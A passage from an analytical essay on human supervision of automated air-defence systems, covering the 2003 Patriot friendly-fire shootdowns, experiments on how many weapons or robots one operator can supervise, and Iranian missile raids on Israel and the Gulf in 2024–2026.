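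The F/A-18 case involved the automatic mode directly. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computer could prepare an engagement but not fire. This safeguard depended on a switch normally used to ready a launcher.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when Patriot operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten. Once the launchers were ready, the first one available fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan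 White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

The missile that the operators saw did not exist. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars close together follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce false missile paths, or "ghost tracks". According to Central Command's summary, in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a battery instead mistook the jet for a missile, and headquarters then designated its flight path as a missile track. These accounts are compatible if the radars created the ghost track while following the jet. Hawley believes the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

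*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report, says two batteries reported the missile. A second radar would normally be good confirmation, but if radars working side by side had caused the false track, their agreement was weak evidence, and headquarters needed a different kind of sensor to check it. The director could also have taken the batteries out of automatic mode before readying the launchers.

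An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He has a good case, at least about the launch itself, because the director believed he could still decide whether to fire when the controls were already arranged so that the launch did not depend on his decision.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

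The Defense Science Board's task force confirmed that there had been few real targets. In 30 days of major combat, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The task force rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, though the ratio is closer to 4,600. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so Patriot had done well against missiles.

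With so many friendly aircraft about, even a rare mistake adds up. Suppose the system wrongly engages one sortie in 10,000. The expected number of wrong engagements is

41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

If it also engages all nine real missiles, it makes about 13 engagements, and 31 percent of them are against friendly aircraft. So a crew that sees the system declare a target should be only about 69 percent confident that the target is hostile, even though the system correctly classifies 9,999 of every 10,000 friendly flights. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

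| Wrong engagements per sortie | Expected over 41,000 sorties | Share of all engagements that hit friends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 result) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

To bring the share down to 1 percent, the system could make only one mistake in about 450,000 sorties.

Sorties are a crude measure of how many chances Patriot had to make an error, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The task force noted that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation must have been far lower than the table suggests. Counting observations instead of sorties does not change the number of real missiles, which was nine, or the share of engagements in 2003 that were wrong, which was two in eleven.

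In a saturation attack, a larger share of the targets is hostile. If 100 missiles arrive while 50 friendly aircraft are flying, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected 0.005 wrong engagements, and nearly everything the system fires at is hostile. The error rate might be higher in a real raid, with debris and more radars interfering with each other. The task force said that Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol and its operators' trust in the software would be needed against heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to Iraq. The Army operated Patriot this way there for a month, with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

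The task force recommended more operator oversight even for future wars, in which it expected Patriots to face the harder task of fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. Its advice was therefore not simply to leave automatic mode off until a large raid starts. That approach would also require someone to notice the raid and change the mode, and on 2 April a false missile track was enough to start that process.

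The task force found other faults that would have made any supervisor less effective. The encrypted IFF "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that no one had fixed it. Patriot, the radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share or match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", and sometimes even its link to battalion headquarters was weak.

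### Watching a machine that is usually right

When the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, the general in charge of its air defence centre described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had misunderstood the job by assuming that a more automatic system needs less skilled people. He thinks it needs more skilled ones.

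An operator who controls each engagement by hand keeps track of what is happening because the work requires it. Once the computer does the work, the operator has to stay alert with little to do, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. When something unusual happens, the operator must work out what the system has been doing, judge whether it is wrong, and intervene in the time left. This takes deep knowledge of how the software classifies tracks. But automation removes the daily practice that builds this knowledge, and a simulator can't easily reproduce situations that nobody has foreseen.

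Patriot crews in Iraq would have had little practice. The 60 batteries had eleven engagements in 30 days, a rate of about one per battery every five and a half months. False tracks were apparently more frequent than engagements. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, said in an account copied in the AI Incident Database that operators were left wondering whether a target was real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". Frequent false tracks might teach a crew to be sceptical, but only if their training allowed it.

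Hawley says that after 1991 the Army gave Patriot operators less training and put less experienced people in the crews, because it believed the automatic mode had proved effective. The evidence for that belief was poor. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) contrasts the official claim that Patriots destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel with a congressional report that put the overall figure below 9 percent. In Hawley's view, an automatic weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

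Hawley tells much of this as a personal story in which he was right early. He wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992, and he recalls an Army investigator telling him that it predicted everything that happened in Iraq. That recollection is weak evidence, but the British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training without relying on it.

Hawley would keep the automatic mode. He cites a saturation attack by ballistic missiles as a clear case for it, and warns that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed. He recommends letting crews build trust through experience, training them on hard cases, and teaching them when the system is likely to be wrong. But he is not very hopeful about this remedy, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

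Bode and Watts, who study international relations, extend the argument beyond Patriot. They catalogued the automatic functions of 28 air defence systems and examined four kinds of system involved in shooting down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that armed forces have changed what counts as an acceptable human role without deciding to. Each upgrade passed another task to the machine, and the operator moved from controlling to watching, but because a person was still present, everyone kept calling it human control. They call this an emerging norm, a shared idea of appropriate behaviour that comes from practice and that no government has stated. They fear that it will lower the standard for human control in talks about future autonomous weapons.

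Bode and Watts argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's result. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three counts. They had about a minute, however, which is more than the few seconds that Bode and Watts say Patriot operators generally have to veto an engagement. More time would have helped only if the crew had used it to wait or to get information from outside.

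Three of Bode and Watts's four cases are weaker evidence that automation displaced a human decision. The captain of Vincennes authorised the launch himself. Bode and Watts say it is uncertain how much control humans had over the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and they infer that the Iranian crew who shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 were operating manually. A person who presses the button still depends on the machine's picture of the sky, and that dependence matters a great deal. But it is a different problem from automatic firing, and taking the weapon out of automatic mode would not solve it.

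### Fixing the causes

A natural reply to both arguments is that the accidents had ordinary causes, which people can fix without giving up automation or relying on operators with unusual powers of concentration. The British board's findings support this, since tighter classification criteria would have excluded the Tornado and a working IFF would have prevented the engagement. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft.

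Not all of these fixes would have saved the F/A-18. The system was tracking a false missile that could not answer an IFF query, so even a perfect transponder on the jet might have made no difference to the track. The appropriate remedies for that accident were better checks between sensors and a clear separation between readying a launcher and permitting it to fire.

The Army's record with known faults also weakens the reply. Ding points out that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Engineers had written a correction, but the Army had not treated it as urgent. Ding blames a procurement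 system that lets soldiers try software only when it is too late to change the design. He also doubts that more experienced crews would have avoided many of the accidents, since the poor IFF left them little time or information to overrule the computer. The Tornado inquiry partly contradicts him, because it found that holding fire for longer would probably have prevented the shootdown.

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, took away their crews' authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for each engagement. Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came, so this did not show that the rule worked. Hawley says that getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. The rule prevented wrong engagements partly by preventing some right ones. It was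 still in force when he wrote in 2017, which counts somewhat against Bode and Watts, because a military did move the decision back to people after these accidents.

The Army later added more oversight to the chain of command, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But courses did not get much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. He reports that similar mistakes kept happening in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

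DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, also found the training lacking. By 2013, ten years after the shootdowns, the Army had tightened its rules about who could give permission to fire, but the office found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in earlier tests. Its report for 2016 still listed the problem among those that could affect the next version of Patriot if the Army did not correct it.

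### Kuwait, March 2026

Friendly fire was again reported over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, when three US Air Force F-15E jets crashed there during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*, CNN). In September, figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as lost to friendly fire, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

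That makes the general cause official but doesn't establish what kind of weapon fired. "Air defences" suggests a battery on the ground, and Kuwait owns Patriots. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a different account from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, in which a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook the American aircraft for enemies and hit all three with three missiles. If this is correct, the pilot made the mistake while drones were attacking his country, and automatic fire was not involved.

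## Experiments on how many decisions one person can supervise

Hawley's doubts about supervision came largely from accidents, which are poor evidence of how often supervisors do well. Researchers running an experiment can decide how much a person has to watch and what goes wrong, and can count successes as well as failures. Most of the relevant experiments involve operators controlling their own drones or missiles. The Pentagon wanted one operator to run several uncrewed aircraft when a single Predator drone still needed a crew of two.

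### Approving, vetoing and setting rules

Supervising a weapon can mean approving each shot, vetoing a shot the machine is about to take, or changing the rules for a whole raid. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, call approval "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception". Changing the rules could mean closing a sector to fire, telling the system not to fire on slow aircraft, or ordering it to stop altogether.

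The time these tasks take grows at different rates as a raid gets bigger. At the ten seconds per target assumed in the earlier time budget, a person needs 200 seconds to approve 20 shots. Vetoing takes just as long if the supervisor examines every target, and saves time only if some go unexamined. Changing the rules is one decision whether there are 20 targets or 200, though it may be slow. An experiment on approvals is therefore weak evidence about whether people can set limits, and vice versa.

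### Twelve missiles and four drones

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulator for Tomahawks, cruise missiles that an operator can redirect in flight. The participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and reassigned them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues take the result to mean that one operator can handle up to 12. Cummings and Guerlain did not test 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the limit for this task lies between 12 and 16.

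Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance fell off once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. It may seem odd that someone with 30 percent of their time free is overloaded, but queues explain a good part of it. If targets appear at random and each takes *s* seconds to handle, the average wait before the operator gets to one is

*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the fraction of time the operator is busy. With ten seconds per target, the wait is 5 seconds for an operator who is busy half the time, about 12 seconds at 70 percent, and 45 seconds at 90 percent.

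An attacker who wants to saturate a defence, however, sends targets together rather than at random times. If eight appear at once, the last one waits 70 seconds, even if the operator was idle beforehand. Averaged over an hour, that operator is busy only about 2 percent of the time. The 70 percent threshold is therefore useful for planning a steady workload but not for judging whether a crew will cope with a raid.

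Twelve is high for this kind of research. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared it with results from other simulators and estimated how much the computer did in each. The table shows some of these results.

| Task in the simulator | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no aids | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drone with autopilot | Person approves | Person | 2 |
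| Attack drones | Person approves | Person approves | 4 |
| Munitions that search an area for targets | Automatic | Person approves or vetoes | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | Person approves | 12 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues associate the rise from about five vehicles per operator to eight or more with giving operators only a veto over navigation or mission decisions. But the Tomahawk operators, who handled the most, still approved the mission decisions and only gave up steering. On this evidence, a designer who wants one person to supervise more weapons should automate all the surrounding tasks before automating the decision itself. The evidence is rough, since the researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, and the original studies mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

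Direct comparisons of approval and veto have produced conflicting results. In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues that the review describes, people supervising up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each action. Cummings and Paul Mitchell had earlier found that a veto could improve performance. Both results are plausible, because having to approve every action keeps a person engaged but also creates queues, and it is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

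Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tried to measure where the time goes. They started from a simple formula for "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can control:

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

*NT* is how long a vehicle can manage without attention, and *IT* is how long the operator takes to deal with it when it can't. A drone that can fly alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of six. This assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waiting time, *WT*, to the time for each interaction:

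fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the same operator's limit drops from 6 to 3.5.

They then tested 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, on a simulated mission in which four drones attacked air defences. Each participant trained for 90 to 120 minutes and did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

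Problems that the operator apparently hadn't noticed caused most of the delay, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for problems waiting in a queue. Including all the delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software, with the smallest cut for the veto version. So the veto relieved operators but didn't stop them from overlooking problems.

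The figure for unnoticed problems is probably too high, because Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was doing nothing, which could include someone who had seen it and was still thinking. They also couldn't isolate the time people need to regain an understanding of one drone after working on another, because mouse clicks showed when a person had selected a drone but not when they had understood its situation. More important for weapons, they measured delays and not how many wrong shots the operators stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how good a safeguard the 30-second veto was.

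The version that gave advice about future workload highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Following a suggestion sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere, and participants unexpectedly became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing. They were doing this planning, which was meant to save attention, when they had the least attention to spare. Large queues built up late in the busier sessions.

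### One commander and a hundred robots

The US military research agency DARPA ran a programme called OFFSET in which swarms of small drones and ground robots searched mock towns. Its results appear to refute the limits above. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its title question with "Yes!" Julie Adams, who led the research on the human side, told IEEE Spectrum that earlier work, including her own, had found that workload rose and performance often fell as the number of ground robots increased.

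The final trial took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones for much of the time. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and software turned these into a workload score every five seconds. About 3 percent of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload.

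The commander supervised a hundred robots by choosing plans for them rather than controlling each one. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a "play" and makes small adjustments to it. The commander might order a survey of a building, and the software would choose suitable vehicles nearby, which would each plan their own route. The team had written the larger mission plans beforehand, so the commander could start a whole phase with one command. This is much closer to setting rules for a raid than to approving shots, so the result doesn't contradict the limit of about twelve missiles.

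Overload depended more on what the commander was trying to do than on the number of vehicles. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and 16 percent of the workload scores in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range, which begins at 60. But the longest unbroken overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came after the visitors had left, while the commander was working out which vehicles were still active, out of action or in need of new batteries. The next day the radio network failed repeatedly and no vehicles flew for the early part of the shift, yet the average workload was almost the same as the day before (50.3 against 50.5).

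A swarm commander therefore has spare capacity while the plan is working, but needs it when something goes wrong. This is awkward for a weapon, because a supervisor is most useful when the tactical picture no longer makes sense.

Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the 3 percent figure. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload, surely a large part of this job, using an average from a model of another task. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the control software. The "enemies" were printed markers that the robots' cameras could read like barcodes, and each robot used a look-up table to identify what it had found, so neither commander had to decide whether an ambiguous object was an airliner.

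### Accepting the machine's answer

A supervisor with enough time may still accept a wrong answer. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a trial by Dunlap and colleagues in which attack drones proposed targets and a person approved or rejected each one, which is supposed to be the safest mode. The operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation the drones attacked more things that weren't targets.

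The largest experiment on the subject used a task closer to air defence. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 seconds for the easier pictures and 7 for the harder ones. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

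People changed their answers 23 percent of the time, but this figure understates the influence of the advice. If half the advice was wrong, it would have agreed with the participants' own answers about half the time, leaving them no reason to switch. They would then have switched in up to 46 percent of the cases where the adviser contradicted them.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied which people defer to an AI. They scored people on their knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. After advice from the AI, people with the lowest scores switched their answers about 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the highest scores 16 percent. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. If that is right, a short introductory course on AI could make an operator more inclined to defer, and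 only deeper training would correct it. But this is a guess, because the study compared different people and didn't train anyone.

It is also unclear how much of the switching was bias. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and an unobscured view, participants averaged 2.65 out of 5, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one described as having "undergone extensive testing and training". Participants given that description switched most often when the adviser was human. Much of the switching may have been the ordinary deference of beginners to anyone who claims to know better.

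For the same reason, the experiment can't show how trained operators behave under time pressure. The harder rounds gave participants less time and more obscured pictures, and also came later in the sequence, so any of these could explain why participants switched their answers slightly more often. Participants also chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start and has probably never formed a separate opinion to defend. This difference suggests that hiding the computer's classification until the operator has entered one could be a simple safeguard against slow threats, though it would be useless against a missile seconds away.

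### Whether oversight can keep pace

The argument that human oversight is too slow is strong for vetoes over single shots in a fast raid. None of these experiments tested a veto lasting only a few seconds, but operators overlooked problems even with a 30-second veto over four drones. Eight missiles would give them far less time and twice as many objects.

How many approvals an operator can handle depends on how fast targets arrive and what else they have to do. The Tomahawk result suggests that a trained person can supervise about a dozen objects when software handles the rest. The danger is that operators start approving out of habit, and giving them more time doesn't prevent this by itself.

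The argument is weakest against limits that people set for the whole system, since one decision can cover any number of targets. OFFSET shows that a person can direct a large group this way, but its mission plans were ready before the robots left the ground. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, in which some participants kept rearranging the schedule, shows the risk of reworking a plan under load. A crew would do better to prepare a few sets of rules before a raid and switch between them than to write new ones during it.

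Stopping the system also takes only one decision and the press of a button, but a person may need minutes to realise that it should be stopped, as the officer on watch above Gettysburg did. The OFFSET commander needed more than three minutes just to assess a friendly swarm. During a real raid, ceasing fire also leaves the ship or base undefended.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to combat, and they could either understate or overstate how well real crews would do. Real crews train for longer than two hours and work in teams, so a colleague may catch what one person misses. *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, by Fox, Stephenson and colleagues, describes Aegis operators as watching several hostile targets at once and alerting their team when they need to. But nobody in these experiments was in danger, and nobody would have died because of a wrong answer.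 Stress raised the heart rate of an OFFSET commander even though visitors were the only worry. I expect that people in combat would still be better at directing a group than at checking each member of it, but I don't expect the particular numbers to hold.

The experiments are least informative about boredom. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had a new problem every two to four minutes, and the OFFSET software never recorded a commander as underloaded. A half-hour session with a volunteer who knows something is about to happen can't reproduce the months a Patriot crew may wait for an engagement. An army could test the effect of boredom by occasionally feeding a simulated friendly aircraft with the wrong label into a crew's ordinary watch, with the launchers disconnected, and recording whether anyone objects.

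## Missile and drone raids on Israel and the Gulf states, 2024–2026

Since April 2024 Iran has fired missiles at Israel, and later at the Gulf states, in some of the largest tests so far of how saturation affects a modern air defence. No laboratory could reproduce the number of missiles or the danger to crews, who might die if they made a mistake. But the raids reveal less about the crews than a half-hour simulation does, because armed forces announce how many missiles they shot down and say almost nothing about who approved the shots.

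### What Iran fired and how much got through

On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, according to USIP's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*. Israel announced that it and its partners had stopped 99 percent of them. That figure is a little too high, since Krzyzaniak (2024), in *Iran's Missile Attack Against Israel*, reports that about nine ballistic missiles hit two military bases, which is nearly 3 percent of the roughly 320 weapons launched. It also credits the defenders with stopping missiles that failed on their own. Eisenstadt and Nadimi (2024), in *Can Iran Restore Its Missile Mojo?*, estimate that about half the ballistic missiles malfunctioned after launch.

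On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 200 medium-range ballistic missiles at Israel, according to American and Iranian officials, though Israeli officials said about 180. *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*, published on the blog Arms Control Wonk, attributes the difference to 20 missiles that failed before Israeli radars could detect them. Videos of 45 or 46 of the launches fit this explanation, since four of those missiles failed, a similar rate. The defenders therefore faced about 180 working missiles, roughly three times as many as in April. The Washington Institute's *Israel's Missile Defense Performance* says about three-quarters were intercepted, whereas The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* gives around 90 percent for both raids of 2024.

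In June 2025 Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones in 12 days. Israel's defence establishment claimed to have intercepted 86 percent of the missiles and 99 percent of the drones, according to Calcalist's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict*. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* supports the missile figure. It counts 59 to 64 missiles that struck Israeli soil and, assuming that a quarter of the 550 malfunctioned, calculates an interception rate of 84 to 86 percent.

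The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing at more than a dozen countries. By late March it had fired roughly 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles, according to *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a study for JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes US–Israeli military cooperation. More than 430 of the ballistic missiles came on the first day. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but Iran was attacking American bases again by July. In November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council told the UN that Iran had fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf states (Kossaify, 2026, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*). *Gulf tensions escalate after US strikes Iranian island* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Kuwait and Bahrain were still intercepting Iranian weapons on 18 November.

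The table compares the claims for Israel with the share of arriving ballistic missiles that didn't hit the country, calculated from reported hits. For June 2025, the calculation excludes missiles that failed on the way, assuming a failure rate of 10 to 25 percent. It makes no such adjustment for 2026 because there is no good estimate of the failure rate.

| Raids on Israel | Ballistic missiles fired | Share intercepted, as claimed or reported | Share of arriving missiles that did not hit |
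|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 | 99% (all weapons) | 84–89% |
| October 2024 | about 200 | 90% | about 75% |
| June 2025 | about 550 | 86% | 84–88% |
| 28 February to 8 April 2026 | 550–650 | 92% (to 22 March) | 84–86% |

The last row uses the Israeli military's figure of 90 impacts, reported in Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026). The claimed 92 percent interception rate, reported in AFP's *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92% intercepted* (2026), was an average since the start of the war that obscured a sharp decline. Cicurel found that 3 percent of the missiles hit populated areas in the first two weeks, but about 27 percent did between 13 and 22 March. Most of the increase came from cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs over several miles. Definitions may also explain part of the gap between claims and hits, because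 excluding missiles that the defenders chose to ignore raises the interception rate.

The Gulf figures are harder for outsiders to check. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the main Gulf target, reported intercepting 537 ballistic missiles and 2,256 drones by the April ceasefire, with interception rates above 95 percent. Fainberg and Fadlon, in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, think the performance was strong but warn that censorship makes the rates hard to verify. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says the United States had not independently verified the rates, though they resemble Ukraine's when it has enough air defence systems.

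Independent analyses of the 2024 raids are more cautious about what a high interception rate proves. Fetter and Wright (2025) analysed both raids and concluded that missile defence can offer "a modest but useful level of protection" against conventional medium-range missiles in some cases. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* repeated their analysis of the October raid and got slightly different numbers, but agreed with Fetter and Wright. They also point out that Israel was defending a small area against missiles without countermeasures such as decoys.

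### How Iron Dome chooses its targets

Iron Dome, the lowest layer of Israel's missile defence, was built to intercept short-range rockets and artillery shells. A battery has a radar, a battle-management computer and three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*.

Many of these rockets are unguided. Once the motor burns out, only gravity and the air act on the rocket, so the computer can work out where it will land while it is still climbing. Ignoring the air, a rocket at height *h* that is rising at speed *v*₁ and moving horizontally at speed *v*₂ will land at a distance of

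*d* = *v*₂ × (*v*₁ + √(*v*₁² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Take a rocket 2,000 metres up, rising at 200 metres per second and moving horizontally at 150. It will land about 7.4 kilometres further on, in 49 seconds. If the radar's estimate of the horizontal speed is wrong by 1 percent, the predicted point moves by 74 metres, which may be the difference between a field and a block of flats. Tracking the rocket for longer improves the estimate but leaves less time to shoot. (Real software also has to allow for air resistance.)

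An Iron Dome battery doesn't intercept rockets that will fall in the sea or on empty land, according to Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome*. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports that if a rocket threatens a protected area, the computer marks it red and within a few seconds evaluates more than 800 ways to intercept it. The computer compares interceptors, launchers and batteries while avoiding no-fire zones and friendly aircraft, then proposes the best solution and sends a request to the operator.

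Accounts differ on what the operator does next. Israel Today says that soldiers always make the final decision and press a firing switch. It quotes an operator named Elisha, who said that when many rockets come at once "we must decide in a flash which ones to take down". Ynet says a 26-year-old battery commander is responsible for deciding what to intercept and where. By contrast, CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards* treats Iron Dome as an automated system that acts within pre-programmed parameters, and the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* puts it in the same class as Phalanx. Block's *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* calls it both "automated" and "human-in-the-loop".

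All of these descriptions could be true of one system. A soldier may press a switch for every rocket on a quiet night and release a whole group during a barrage, or the battery may have an automatic setting, as Patriot does. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile defence expert, told Reuters that a launcher can fire all 20 interceptors in about ten seconds. At half a second per shot, a crew can't examine targets one by one. But Rubin was describing what the launcher can do, and crews may seldom fire that fast. The soldiers' accounts are first-hand, but they come from wartime interviews and don't include the most useful figure, how often operators reject what the computer proposes.

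### Who shot at what

Iron Dome was only a small part of the defence against Iran's ballistic missiles. Israel used Arrow-3 to intercept them above the atmosphere, Arrow-2 inside it and David's Sling lower down. By 2026 it had also upgraded Iron Dome to intercept missiles that got past the other systems. American THAAD batteries, which intercept ballistic missiles at high altitude, and Aegis ships added to these defences. In June 2025 American forces reportedly fired over 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, which the ships use to intercept missiles in space, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*.

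The Gulf states also divided targets by speed and altitude. They used THAAD and the PAC-3 version of Patriot against ballistic missiles, and shorter-range systems against drones and cruise missiles. Fighter jets went after drones further out, and the UAE also used Apache helicopters against them.

The defenders also divided the work by location. Israel's military said American, British, French, Jordanian and Saudi forces helped intercept the weapons Iran launched in April 2024, many of them outside Israeli airspace. Jordan shot down drones crossing its own territory. Axios' *How Israel's high-tech defenses beat back Iran's drone and missile barrage* (2024) reports a theory that Iran sent the slow drones first to exhaust the defences before the fast missiles arrived. If that was the plan, the division of labour worked against it, because allied pilots and crews far from Israel could intercept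 many of the drones.

Cooperation between governments went less far. In January 2026 US Central Command opened a joint air defence cell at Al Udeid air base in Qatar and placed American officers in Gulf command centres to share information and help with joint decisions to engage. Cicurel still had to recommend assigning each target to the best available system instead of the nearest national one. He estimates that by late March Bahrain had used 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors, while Saudi Arabia had used about 10 percent of its interceptors of all kinds. He calculated these figures from assumed stocks, so they could be far from the true values. In theory, a computer could distribute the interceptions more evenly. But a Patriot battery defends only the area around it, so Saudi missiles would have to be moved to help Bahrain, and the Saudi government would have to agree to give them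 up.

### What the defenders ran out of

Most analysts of the 2026 war name interceptors as the main shortage. By May the United States had used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and received 172 in the fiscal year, according to CSIS figures in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). In July CSIS estimated that about 65 percent of the American stock was gone and fewer than 1,000 interceptors remained, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). Officials later told the New York Times that American forces had used more than 1,500 and had fewer than 1,700 left, according to El Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*. Those figures imply a smaller loss, about half the stock.

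Even the larger number, 1,700 interceptors, is enough for only about 850 ballistic missiles, because crews usually fire at least two at each. US intelligence believes that Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran's Missiles. China's Will Be a Far Greater Challenge*. The comparison leaves out allied stocks and any missiles that Iran loses on the ground, but it explains why American commanders began to ration interceptors.

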